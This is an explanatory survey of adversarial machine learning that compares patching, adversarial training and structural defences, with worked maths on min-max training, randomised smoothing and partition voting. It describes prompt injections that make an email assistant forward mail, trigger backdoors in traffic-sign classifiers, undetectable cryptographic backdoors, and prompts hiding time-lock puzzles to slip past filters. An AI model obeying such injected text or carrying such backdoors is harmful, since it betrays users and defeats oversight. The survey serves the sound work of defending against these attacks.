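# Patching specific attacks, adversarial training and robust design as defences for AI models

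## The attacks and the three kinds of defence

Because a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data, an attacker can make it misbehave in two ways without breaking into the computer that runs it. In an *evasion attack*, the attacker crafts an input that makes the trained model err, without changing the model itself. In a *poisoning attack*, the attacker plants or alters training data so that the trained model has a fault. The study of these attacks and the defences against them is called adversarial machine learning. Developers defend their models in three broad ways: they collect known attacks and patch each one, they train the model against attacks, or they design the system so that a whole class of attack cannot reach its goal. Most defences look good when they are published, but it is much harder to tell which ones still work against new attacks and on later models.

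The textbook evasion attack alters a picture. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that AlexNet, an image-recognition network, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest pixel changes that would make it give a label they had chosen. They succeeded with every image they tried. The altered photographs look the same as the originals to a person, but AlexNet labelled a whole set of photographs of different things as ostriches. Many altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data, so an attacker can start work without access to the target model.

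Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of why this is possible. A linear model multiplies each of *n* pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every pixel by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum moves by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. Because a photograph has so many pixels, this change can be large even when no pixel changes visibly. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to share the weakness. An attack they built on that assumption, using a single step of calculation, made one digit-reading network misclassify 89.4% of altered images.

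With language models, the crafted input is text. An assistant inside an email program, for example, receives the user's instructions and the contents of the inbox through the same channel, so a sentence in an email can act as an instruction, even when the user has only asked for a summary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes one email that gets the assistant to forward the user's mail to an inbox the attacker controls, and another that makes it send similar malicious emails to everyone in the contact list.

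Poisoning takes more preparation and is harder to notice. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of American traffic signs on data to which they had added doctored pictures, each with a false label and an image about the size of a Post-it note stuck on the sign. This gave the classifier a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. With a yellow square as the trigger, the classifier scored 89.3% on clean pictures, against 90.0% for one trained only on clean data, and classified about 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. When they put a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the classifier classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A buyer who checks such a model on ordinary pictures will find nothing wrong, because none of them contains the trigger. Retraining part of the network on clean pictures of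 Swedish signs did not remove the backdoor. Accuracy on Swedish signs was then 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it.

### Origins in spam filtering

Both kinds of attack are older than the current generation of neural networks. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) date its start to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email would get it past a linear filter and leave the message readable. Vassilev and colleagues list poisoning attacks on the automatic generation of worm signatures in 2006 and on spam classifiers in 2008.

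Spammers misspelled suspicious words and padded their messages with innocent ones to get past filters. In 2005 they moved the text into attached images. Filter designers responded with fingerprints of known spam images and software that read the text in them, and spammers then added noise to the images. Biggio and Roli call this a reactive arms race, in which each side learns from the other's last move, and they note that it gives designers no defence against attacks that have not happened yet. They advise designers to simulate the attacker before deployment.

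*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) turned that simulation into an optimisation problem. The targets were detectors of malicious PDF files, which compute a score *g*(*x*) for a file *x* and raise the alarm when the score is high. The attacker starts from a malicious file and follows the slope of *g* downhill to look for the lowest-scoring file within a set distance. The attacker could only add content, because removing it from a PDF is not feasible. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) reports that adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to evade a linear detector. Szegedy and colleagues had independently found the image version of the attack, and their result, presented in 2014, made the subject famous. Biggio and Roli complain, with some justice, that many later papers date the field from that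 result.

### Threat models and success rates

A claim that a defence works means little without a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants and knows, what they may change, and what resources they have. The ostrich attacker could change any pixel, but only slightly. The PDF attacker could add content but not remove it. Someone who writes an email to an assistant can write anything, which is one reason results on images carry over poorly to text.

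The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how any change to the input will change the output. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Many attacks fall in between and are called *grey-box*. For example, an attacker who knows roughly what kind of model is in use can train a substitute, attack that, and hope the attack also works on the original. Attackers rarely have white-box access to commercial models, but testers like to use it because it shows the worst case.

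Two terms are specific to language models. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone without the authority to give them. It is *direct* if the user types it and *indirect* if it sits in an email, web page or document that the model reads. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an indirect injection. The position of the text can matter more than its wording. *TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) found that the same attack succeeded 18% of the time as a follow-up message and 53% of the time inside retrieved content.

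Those percentages are *attack success rates*, the share of either attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. It matters which is used, because if an attacker makes a hundred attempts at each of ten scenarios and succeeds once in each, the rate is 1% of attempts but 100% of scenarios. Success can also be hard to define. It is clear whether an image classifier gave the wrong label, but with a jailbreak somebody has to decide whether the answer was really harmful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers now commonly use another language model to judge this, and an attack can fool that model too. The email case is easier to judge, since it only requires checking whether the assistant forwarded the mail.

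Tests also differ in whether the attacker can respond to the defence. A *static test* runs the defence against a fixed set of attacks collected beforehand. An *adaptive attack* is designed or optimised against the particular defence under test.

### One email assistant, three defences

Suppose a company ships an assistant that can read a user's inbox and send mail. An attacker sends a user an email with a hidden line telling the assistant to forward anything about invoices to an outside address, and the assistant does so.

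The quickest defence is a *patch*, a fix aimed at one known attack or a short list of them. (The field also uses the word for a printed sticker that fools cameras.) The developer writes a filter rule that blocks the offending wording, or adds a line to the assistant's standing instructions. The rule can go live the same day, but the attacker can then evade it by rephrasing or translating the attack. A developer can do better by keeping a *catalogue*, a maintained list of known attacks. Its value depends on its *coverage*, the number of distinct techniques it contains, so a thousand examples of one pattern count as one technique. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) sorts direct injections into a handful of such patterns, including plain insertion of a command, explicit cancelling of earlier instructions, and text that mimics earlier turns of the conversation.

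In the strict form of *adversarial training*, an automated attacker writes new injections against the current assistant, the developer trains the assistant to ignore the ones that worked, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their digit-reading network, updating the altered images throughout training, and its error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on random noise of the same size still erred on 86.2% and 90.4% of attacks, so the benefit came from aiming the changes at the model's weak points rather than from variety alone. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so it is weak evidence of how well the network would resist a stronger one.

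A *structural defence* is designed on the assumption that attacks on the model will sometimes succeed. Vassilev and colleagues mention designs that use several models with different permissions, or that let a model touch untrusted sources only through a narrow interface. For the email assistant, this might mean that one model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns a summary, which ordinary program code shows to the user. A second model can send mail, but it receives only the user's own request, never the text of an email or anything derived from it. A hidden line can still corrupt the summary, but whatever its wording or language, it cannot cause mail to be sent, because nothing that reads it is able to send mail. The drawback is that the user can no longer tell the assistant to do whatever Anna asks in her last message. The protection is also lost if a later version passes the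 summary to the second model for convenience.

The three kinds of defence are not always distinct. The most important confusion is between patching and adversarial training. Many developers fine-tune a model on a collection of old attacks and describe the result as robust. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined one such model, Meta SecAlign, whose developers had reported a 2% success rate for the fixed injections in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks. Under an attack that kept rewriting its injections in response to the model, the rate was 96%. Meta SecAlign uses training, but it behaved like a patch against a new attack. The paper distinguishes the two by whether the attacks are optimised inside the training loop, and adds that even then the benefit extends only to the kind of attack in the loop. Structural defences can also be hard to classify,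 because if a model decides which senders are trusted, the design depends on a judgement that an attacker can try to corrupt.

### What holding up requires

A reliable defence has to stop attacks that its developers had not seen. Researchers approximate these with *held-out attacks*, which they keep out of training and use only for testing. A new technique is a much harder test than a new wording of a familiar one, so a claim of success on unseen attacks is difficult to judge without knowing which kind was tested.

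A defence also has to stop attackers who know how it works. Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the design, which is sensible for a product that anyone can buy and probe. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested for this by training a small language model to write injections against each defended model in turn.

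The defences also differ in how well they carry over to a new model. A filter rule carries over unchanged, though it may have been of little use. Adversarial training changes only the old model's parameters, so a developer who trains a replacement from scratch has to repeat it. A permission boundary sits outside the model and should survive the change, unless the new product adds features that bypass it.

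Finally, the system has to keep its *utility*, meaning its ability to do its ordinary work. An assistant that refuses every request would be safe but useless. *MINE* (2026) reports that, in a test on questions about documents, two existing defences kept attack success low only by discarding the document, and their accuracy fell to 6.20% and 9.80%. The inventors of a competing defence ran that comparison, so it calls for some caution, but an attack success rate is of little use without a utility figure. Smaller losses are common. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean inputs, and Vassilev and colleagues describe the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent.

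### What each kind of evidence can show

Only a proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of. A *certified guarantee* is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output. A guarantee about small changes to pixels doesn't cover large ones, and someone writing a malicious email doesn't have to stay within such a limit. The best way to find out what caused an improvement is a controlled experiment, such as the comparison with random noise, in which researchers train models that differ only in the defence. These experiments tend to use small models and whatever attacks the experimenters chose.

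Re-tests by adaptive attackers can show that a defence is broken but not that it is secure, since a failed attack may only mean that the attackers lacked time or imagination. Public contests bring in more people's ideas, though the results still cover only what entrants found under the rules and in the time allowed. More than 500 people took part in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues. On a selected subset of scenarios, they collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) released a dataset from another such contest. Later researchers can reuse its attacks, but only as a static test.

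Records of fixes describe real products. They show which attacks were found and how fast the developer responded, but they omit attacks that nobody noticed. Developers' own measurements over successive models are the most direct evidence of whether protection lasts, but they are also the hardest to interpret, because the developer picks the test and may replace it between releases. The model, its training and the surrounding filters can also all change at once. Rando and colleagues add that companies often update and patch their models without announcing it, so an outsider who repeats last year's attack and sees it fail may not know what stopped it.

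## What has been proved about each kind of defence

An attacker needs only one attack that works, so a system is only as robust as its performance against the attack it handles worst. Let *C* be the set of all classes of attack, and let *R*(*c*) be the share of scenarios in which the system survives the best possible attacker who uses only class *c*. The system's robustness is the smallest *R*(*c*) over all of *C*. A tester with a catalogue finds the smallest value over a subset of *C*, which cannot be lower than the minimum over the full set. The test therefore overestimates robustness unless the catalogue includes the class the system handles worst.

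*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) applies this inequality to prompt injection. It cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one technique, turn injection. The unrestricted attacker could also have used turn injection, so it must have missed attacks that were available to it.

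Patches have the same limit. Blocking one class of attack improves the worst case only if the model was weakest against that class, and then only to the level of its next weakest point. A patch can still prevent real harm by stopping a common attack, even if the worst case doesn't change.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training on a mathematical footing. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss *L* small, where the loss measures how wrong the model is on an input *x* with correct label *y*. They let an attacker first add a change δ to the input, chosen from a set *S* of allowed changes, such as all changes of at most ε per pixel. The objective becomes:

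min over θ of E [ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

E stands for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. If the loss is small for the worst δ in *S*, it is small for every δ in *S*, so a good solution protects against all allowed attacks, including those nobody has invented yet. This guarantee does not cover changes outside *S*.

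The difficulty is in computing the inner maximum. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* notes that computing a network's accuracy under attack is in general NP-hard, which means that no efficient exact method is likely to exist. Mądry and colleagues therefore approximate the worst change with *projected gradient descent*, which works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of *x*.
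2. Calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which each coordinate would raise the loss.
3. Move every coordinate by a small fixed step in that direction.
4. If the result has left the allowed set, move it back to the nearest point inside (the projection).
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising or the steps run out.

The developer then trains the model on the resulting input, in the cycle described earlier. Goodfellow and colleagues used the version of the attack with a single large step.

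To check how well the approximation works, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they accepted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. The guarantee therefore follows logically from a perfect solution, but whether a trained network has reached one has to be tested by experiment.

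Suppose a linear classifier accepts an input when its score, a weighted sum, is positive. With weights (1, −2, 0.5) and input (1, 0.1, 0.2), the score is 1 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.3 lowers the score most by moving each one the full 0.3 against the sign of its weight, to (0.7, 0.4, −0.1). This reduces the score by 0.3 × (1 + 2 + 0.5) = 1.05, to −0.15. Projected gradient descent with steps of 0.1 from the original input reaches this point in three steps, passing through scores of 0.55 and 0.20. A fourth step would leave the allowed set, and the projection would undo it.

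A patch that blocks exactly that point achieves almost nothing. The neighbouring point (0.71, 0.4, −0.1) scores −0.14, and infinitely many others also work.

Adversarial training would change the weights instead. With weights (1, −0.5, 0), the same input scores 0.95, and the same attacker can lower this by at most 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, to 0.50. No change within the limit can flip the decision, and we can prove this without searching for attacks because the worst case of a linear score has an exact formula. If the attacker can change each coordinate by 0.7, the score can fall by 1.05 to −0.10, and the new classifier fails too. The decision can flip once the limit exceeds the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is about 0.26 for the old weights and 0.63 for the new ones. The new weights also ignore the third coordinate and any useful information in it.

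### The limits of adversarial training

Making a model ignore some of the information in its inputs should reduce its accuracy on clean inputs, and theorists disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues built a toy problem where it is unavoidable in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Each example has the label +1 or −1 and one strong feature, which matches the label with probability 0.95. It also has many weak features that are each only slightly correlated with the label, although their average predicts it more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by a small amount cannot flip the strong feature, but can make all the weak ones correlate with the wrong label.

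The strong feature is misleading in 5% of clean examples. A classifier that is right on 99% of clean examples can get at most a fifth of these wrong, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of them. The attacker can create the same conflict between strong and weak features in the 95% of examples where the strong feature is right, and the classifier will then be correct at most a fifth of the time. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19%. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76% under attack, and one that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without the attack. More data does not help, because the conflict is in the distribution.

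A result on the toy problem also supports adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a standard method for training linear classifiers reaches over 99% accuracy on clean examples but less than 1% under attack, and that the same method finds the robust solution when it uses the min-max objective.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that real images differ from the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues. In four image datasets, pictures from different classes are much further apart than the changes attackers can make in experiments. The paper proves that a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists for data with this property. The two theorems are compatible because the toy problem assumes that no such classifier exists, as Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge. The 2020 result is more relevant to photographs, but it doesn't show that such a classifier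 can be found from a limited set of examples.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, showed why a robust classifier can be hard to find. Their data form two overlapping bell-shaped clouds in *d* dimensions, one for each label. A single training example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error on clean data. Learning one that also resists changes of a fixed size per coordinate takes a number of examples roughly proportional to √*d*, so a hundred times as many coordinates requires about ten times as many examples. They proved a nearly matching lower bound for every learning algorithm, so a better training method can't remove the need for more examples on this data.

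The result depends on how the data are distributed. In a second model, every coordinate of a clean example is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before classification removes small changes, so one example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues use this to explain why researchers had done so well on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly black or white. Good results on MNIST are therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on ordinary photographs.

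The extra examples need not have labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into one part for accuracy and another for stability under small changes, which a developer can measure without labels. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that a larger training set can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) nevertheless places the main difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalise to new examples, and stresses the amount of training data.

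A developer also has to choose the set *S*, and protection against one kind of change can conflict with protection against another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved this for the toy problem with strong and weak features in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. One attacker can shift every feature slightly, and another can change any features by a total of up to 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists the slight shifts, but the second attacker can flip that feature from +1 to −1. A classifier that relies on the weak features is barely affected by a total change of 2 because there are so many of them, but slight shifts to all of them defeat it. Averaged over the two attackers, every classifier has an error rate of at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

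Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for an attacker who can either add a little noise to a picture or rotate and move it. Moving a picture by up to three pixels in each direction can put the strong feature in any of 49 positions, where a classifier may confuse it with weak ones. For a class of linear classifiers on the toy data, an attacker who mixes the two kinds of change, such as a little noise with a small rotation, succeeds more often than one who has to pick one kind for each input. Training on a list of perturbation types can therefore leave a model open to combinations of them, much as a catalogue of specific attacks does. Tramèr and Boneh warn that their distributions are much simpler than real data, so the theorems do not prove that robust image classifiers are impossible.

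### Certificates from smoothing and voting

Some structural defences have a guarantee that does not depend on finding the worst attack. *Randomised smoothing*, which works with any classifier, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an input, repeats this many times, and returns the class that the underlying classifier chose most often. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved exactly how much protection this gives.

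Suppose there are two classes, and the underlying classifier chooses the winner with probability *p* under the noise. The attacker cannot alter the result with any change whose Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is below

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point with a share *p* of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. For σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1.28 and the radius *R* is about 0.64. With more than two classes, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely classes.

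The proof finds the worst classifier consistent with the known *p*, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. After a change of length *r*, this classifier's original class has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ), which stays above one half as long as *r* is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*). Every other classifier with the same *p* does at least as well. Since the worst classifier is possible, nobody can prove a larger radius from *p* alone.

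The proof holds for any classifier, so the same wrapper works on a new model, although the developer has to measure *p* again. The developer measures *p* by random sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Taking more samples can make that chance as small as the developer wants.

The protected region is small, however. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 covers a change to a single value of up to 163 of the usual 255 brightness levels. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture, the radius covers less than half a level per value. A slight rotation of the picture can easily fall outside it. More noise gives a larger radius for the same *p*, but it also makes the picture harder to classify, which lowers accuracy.

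A small change to a text is harder to define. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a certificate for SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. The proof assumes that the attacker's added text stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. This is plausible for the gibberish strings that some automated attacks produce, but an attacker can get around the assumption by writing ordinary persuasive prose, which still works with a few typing errors.

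Voting can also protect against poisoned data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a fixed rule to assign each training sample to one of *k* separate parts, based only on the sample's content. The developer trains one classifier on each part, and the classifiers vote on every new input. An inserted or deleted sample affects only one part, so it can switch at most one vote, and each switched vote reduces the winner's lead by at most two.

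Suppose the winner leads by 30 votes to 14. An attacker must switch eight votes to tie the count at 22. If ties go to the original winner, the guarantee covers eight poisoned samples, and otherwise it covers seven. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, because it removes one sample and inserts another that may land in a different part. A guarantee against seven changes therefore covers only three altered samples.

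Within those numbers, the poisoned samples can contain anything. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data.

The guarantees often cover only a very small amount of poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images against only nine insertions into the training data, compared with more than 500 on the simpler MNIST digits. Splitting the training data into more parts gives more votes, but each classifier then learns from less data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains better guarantees by using each sample to train several classifiers. There may be little room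 for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoned data any learner can tolerate. If the conjecture is right, voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible.

### Undetectable backdoors

Partition voting assumes that whoever trains the classifiers follows the procedure. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied the case where the trainer is the attacker. In their example, a bank pays an outside company for a model that decides on loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it turn any rejected application into an approved one by changing a few minor details, and it sells this service to applicants.

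One construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a component that changes the model's output when an input has a valid signature hidden in its details. If the bank can only submit inputs, it would have to forge a signature to find an input that makes the model misbehave. Even if the bank obtains some doctored applications, it cannot use them to make a new one.

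Access to the model's weights and training data does not always help the bank detect tampering. For certain networks built on random features, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the company can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers it uses. Any efficient method for telling the resulting network from an honestly trained one would also solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer relies on a different hardness assumption.

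A classifier can have an adversarial example for every input even though no efficient test can distinguish it from a perfectly robust one. This is a serious obstacle to certifying a model from an untrusted supplier. Smoothing helps if the buyer knows how large the secret changes to the input are, but the supplier can design around it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a malicious trainer can corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input. The smoothing certificate would still correctly guarantee that the answer stays the same near that input, but the answer would be wrong.

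The proofs that apply when the weights are visible cover a narrow range of models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 result applies to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which excludes ordinary pre-trained models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern image networks but gives a formal proof only for an idealised setting.

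*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that some deep networks can be given a backdoor that even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of noticing. The proof requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that strongly compresses the input, the later layers to roughly preserve distances, and the inputs to be whole numbers within a fixed range. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, which is the reverse of the usual adversarial example. The paper also reports that the backdoor in the 2022 lattice construction, though hard to detect, gives its owner no special power, because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

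An attacker who can only poison data is weaker than a malicious trainer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. Installing such a rule means learning it from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule. An attacker cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn. The argument does not apply to the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because their trainer also controls the random numbers.

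Kaneko makes the large assumption that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger. The buyer of the traffic-sign classifier described earlier has never seen the yellow square, and so has no examples to learn from. The theorem shows that recovering the rule from examples is no harder than installing it, but does not cover how to get the examples.

Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a program that adds two numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To get *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and adds the two results. Each question is effectively random, so an attacker who has corrupted the answer for a particular *x* and *y* gains little. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very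 unlikely.

They prove that similar methods work for machine-learning models when the correct labels nearly follow a simple mathematical form, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody has shown that this holds for recognising photographs or answering questions. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves that defence is impossible for defenders with realistic computing power when the models are complex enough for their workings to be hidden, as they are in obfuscated software.

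### The hardness of filtering

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter in front of a language model cannot block every harmful prompt if it runs much faster than the model. The proof uses *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. The attacker puts a harmful instruction inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. An innocent prompt can be worded in many ways, so the attacker can let the puzzle determine which wording to use. The model recovers the puzzle from the wording, solves it and follows the instruction. The faster filter cannot solve the puzzle or tell that the prompt contains one.

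The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a puzzle, that the filter is much weaker than the model, and that the model is built to decode such prompts. Ball and colleagues can drop the limit on the filter's speed if the model and the attacker share a secret key, or if the model has a public key for encryption. A further theorem covers filters on the model's output, including some that use more computation than the model, but it relies on a specially constructed model and standard of harm.

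Ball and colleagues prove that models exist for which external filters fail. They conclude, more broadly, that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. They accept that their model is contrived, but argue that attackers have exploited contrived weaknesses before, as in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts. This is a reasonable warning about filters in general, but it does not show that the models companies sell today have this particular weakness, or that a filter as capable as the model would fail.

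In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) study wrappers that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. They prove that no wrapper can simultaneously leave every safe prompt unchanged, give similar prompts similar rewrites and make every result safe. If a safe prompt is changed gradually into an unsafe one, the wrapper leaves it unchanged until it reaches the boundary. Because the rewrites cannot jump suddenly, the wrapper must also leave the prompt on the boundary unchanged, and that prompt does not count as safe. If the danger also rises steeply enough beyond the boundary, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe after rewriting. Bhatt and colleagues checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

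The mathematics is sound, but few practical filters meet its conditions. Text changes in discrete steps, and a filter can refuse a prompt instead of rewriting it smoothly. For a finite set of prompts, the corresponding theorem shows only that a wrapper that makes everything safe must give at least two different prompts the same rewrite. A filter that replaces every unsafe prompt with the same harmless message is designed to do this. Bhatt and colleagues exclude hard blocklists, filters on outputs, safety training and changes to the model's architecture from their result.

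Neither set of theorems rules out security by isolation, as in the split email assistant described earlier, because that design does not depend on recognising an injection.

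## Controlled experiments on image classifiers and Go programs

Image classifiers suit controlled experiments on adversarial training because researchers can specify exactly which changes the attacker may make and judge success from the label alone. Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The attacker may usually change each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, a limit written as 8/255. Researchers mainly report accuracy under attack, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly after the attacker has tried to alter each one.

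An ordinary network has no resistance at this limit. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18, a small standard image network, without any defence. It labelled 94.36% of clean test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 49.09% when the attacker could change each value by one level, to 4.86% at two levels, and to zero at four.

### Single-step and multi-step training

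The training that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced needs little compute because each attack takes a single step, but it can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports on a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, that was trained against single-step attacks and then tested with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four stronger attacks. Its accuracy under attack was 61.58% with a limit of 4/255 and 0.00% with a limit of 8/255, though at the higher limit it still labelled 84.89% of clean images correctly.

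Researchers call this collapse *catastrophic overfitting*. Single-step training only requires the loss to be small at the one point where the step lands. A network can achieve that by becoming less sensitive to small changes in general, or by bending its loss surface around each training image so that the first gradient points in a harmless direction. In the second case, an attacker still fools the network by taking several small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. Developers who compute their training attacks in advance run a similar risk, because those attacks stay the same while the model changes.

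Starting the single step from a random point raised accuracy under attack to 35.77% at 8/255, but at 10/255 it was zero again. The best single-step variant in the comparison reached 42.43% at 8/255 and 25.89% at 10/255. Against an ordinary 50-step attack, the same variant scored 51.31% at 8/255, so a tester who used only that attack would have overestimated its accuracy by about nine points.

Single-step training was still unreliable in late 2026. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast setup in which half the runs collapse. With a guard that checks for signs of collapse, none of the four runs collapsed, and a ResNet-18 scored 50.45% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Only a multi-step method that needs several times as much compute scored higher in the main comparison.

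Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with projected gradient descent inside the training loop. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ResNet-18 trained this way correctly labels 80.90% of clean images and 42.14% under AutoAttack. Amini and colleagues got 83.59% and 47.77% from a similar network, using an attack that gives nearly the same results as AutoAttack. Compared with ordinary training, this method lowers clean accuracy by ten percentage points or more and raises accuracy under attack from zero to between 40% and 50%.

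This protection has held up against new attacks within the limit. AutoAttack appeared in 2020, three years after the work of Mądry and colleagues, yet when Hou and colleagues switched from projected gradient descent to AutoAttack, their ResNet-18's accuracy fell only about two points from 44.35%. That is good evidence for the conjecture that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better than projected gradient descent.

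The protection generalises to new images less well than accuracy on clean images does. Amini and colleagues examined a leading robust network that, under attack, correctly labelled 93.44% of its training images but only 73.87% of test images. On clean images the gap was much smaller, 99.15% against 93.27%. Longer training can also reduce accuracy under attack on test images, so many developers stop training early. In one of Hou and colleagues' runs, this accuracy peaked at 48.01% but averaged 44.90% over the last five passes through the data.

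### The RobustBench record

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness. Its maintainers count more than 3,000 papers on the subject and consider it unclear which methods work and which only produce inflated results. They run a standard test, AutoAttack, on every entry and restrict the kinds of defence they accept so that the test stays meaningful. They also welcome adaptive attacks from outsiders, especially on entries whose robustness AutoAttack may overestimate.

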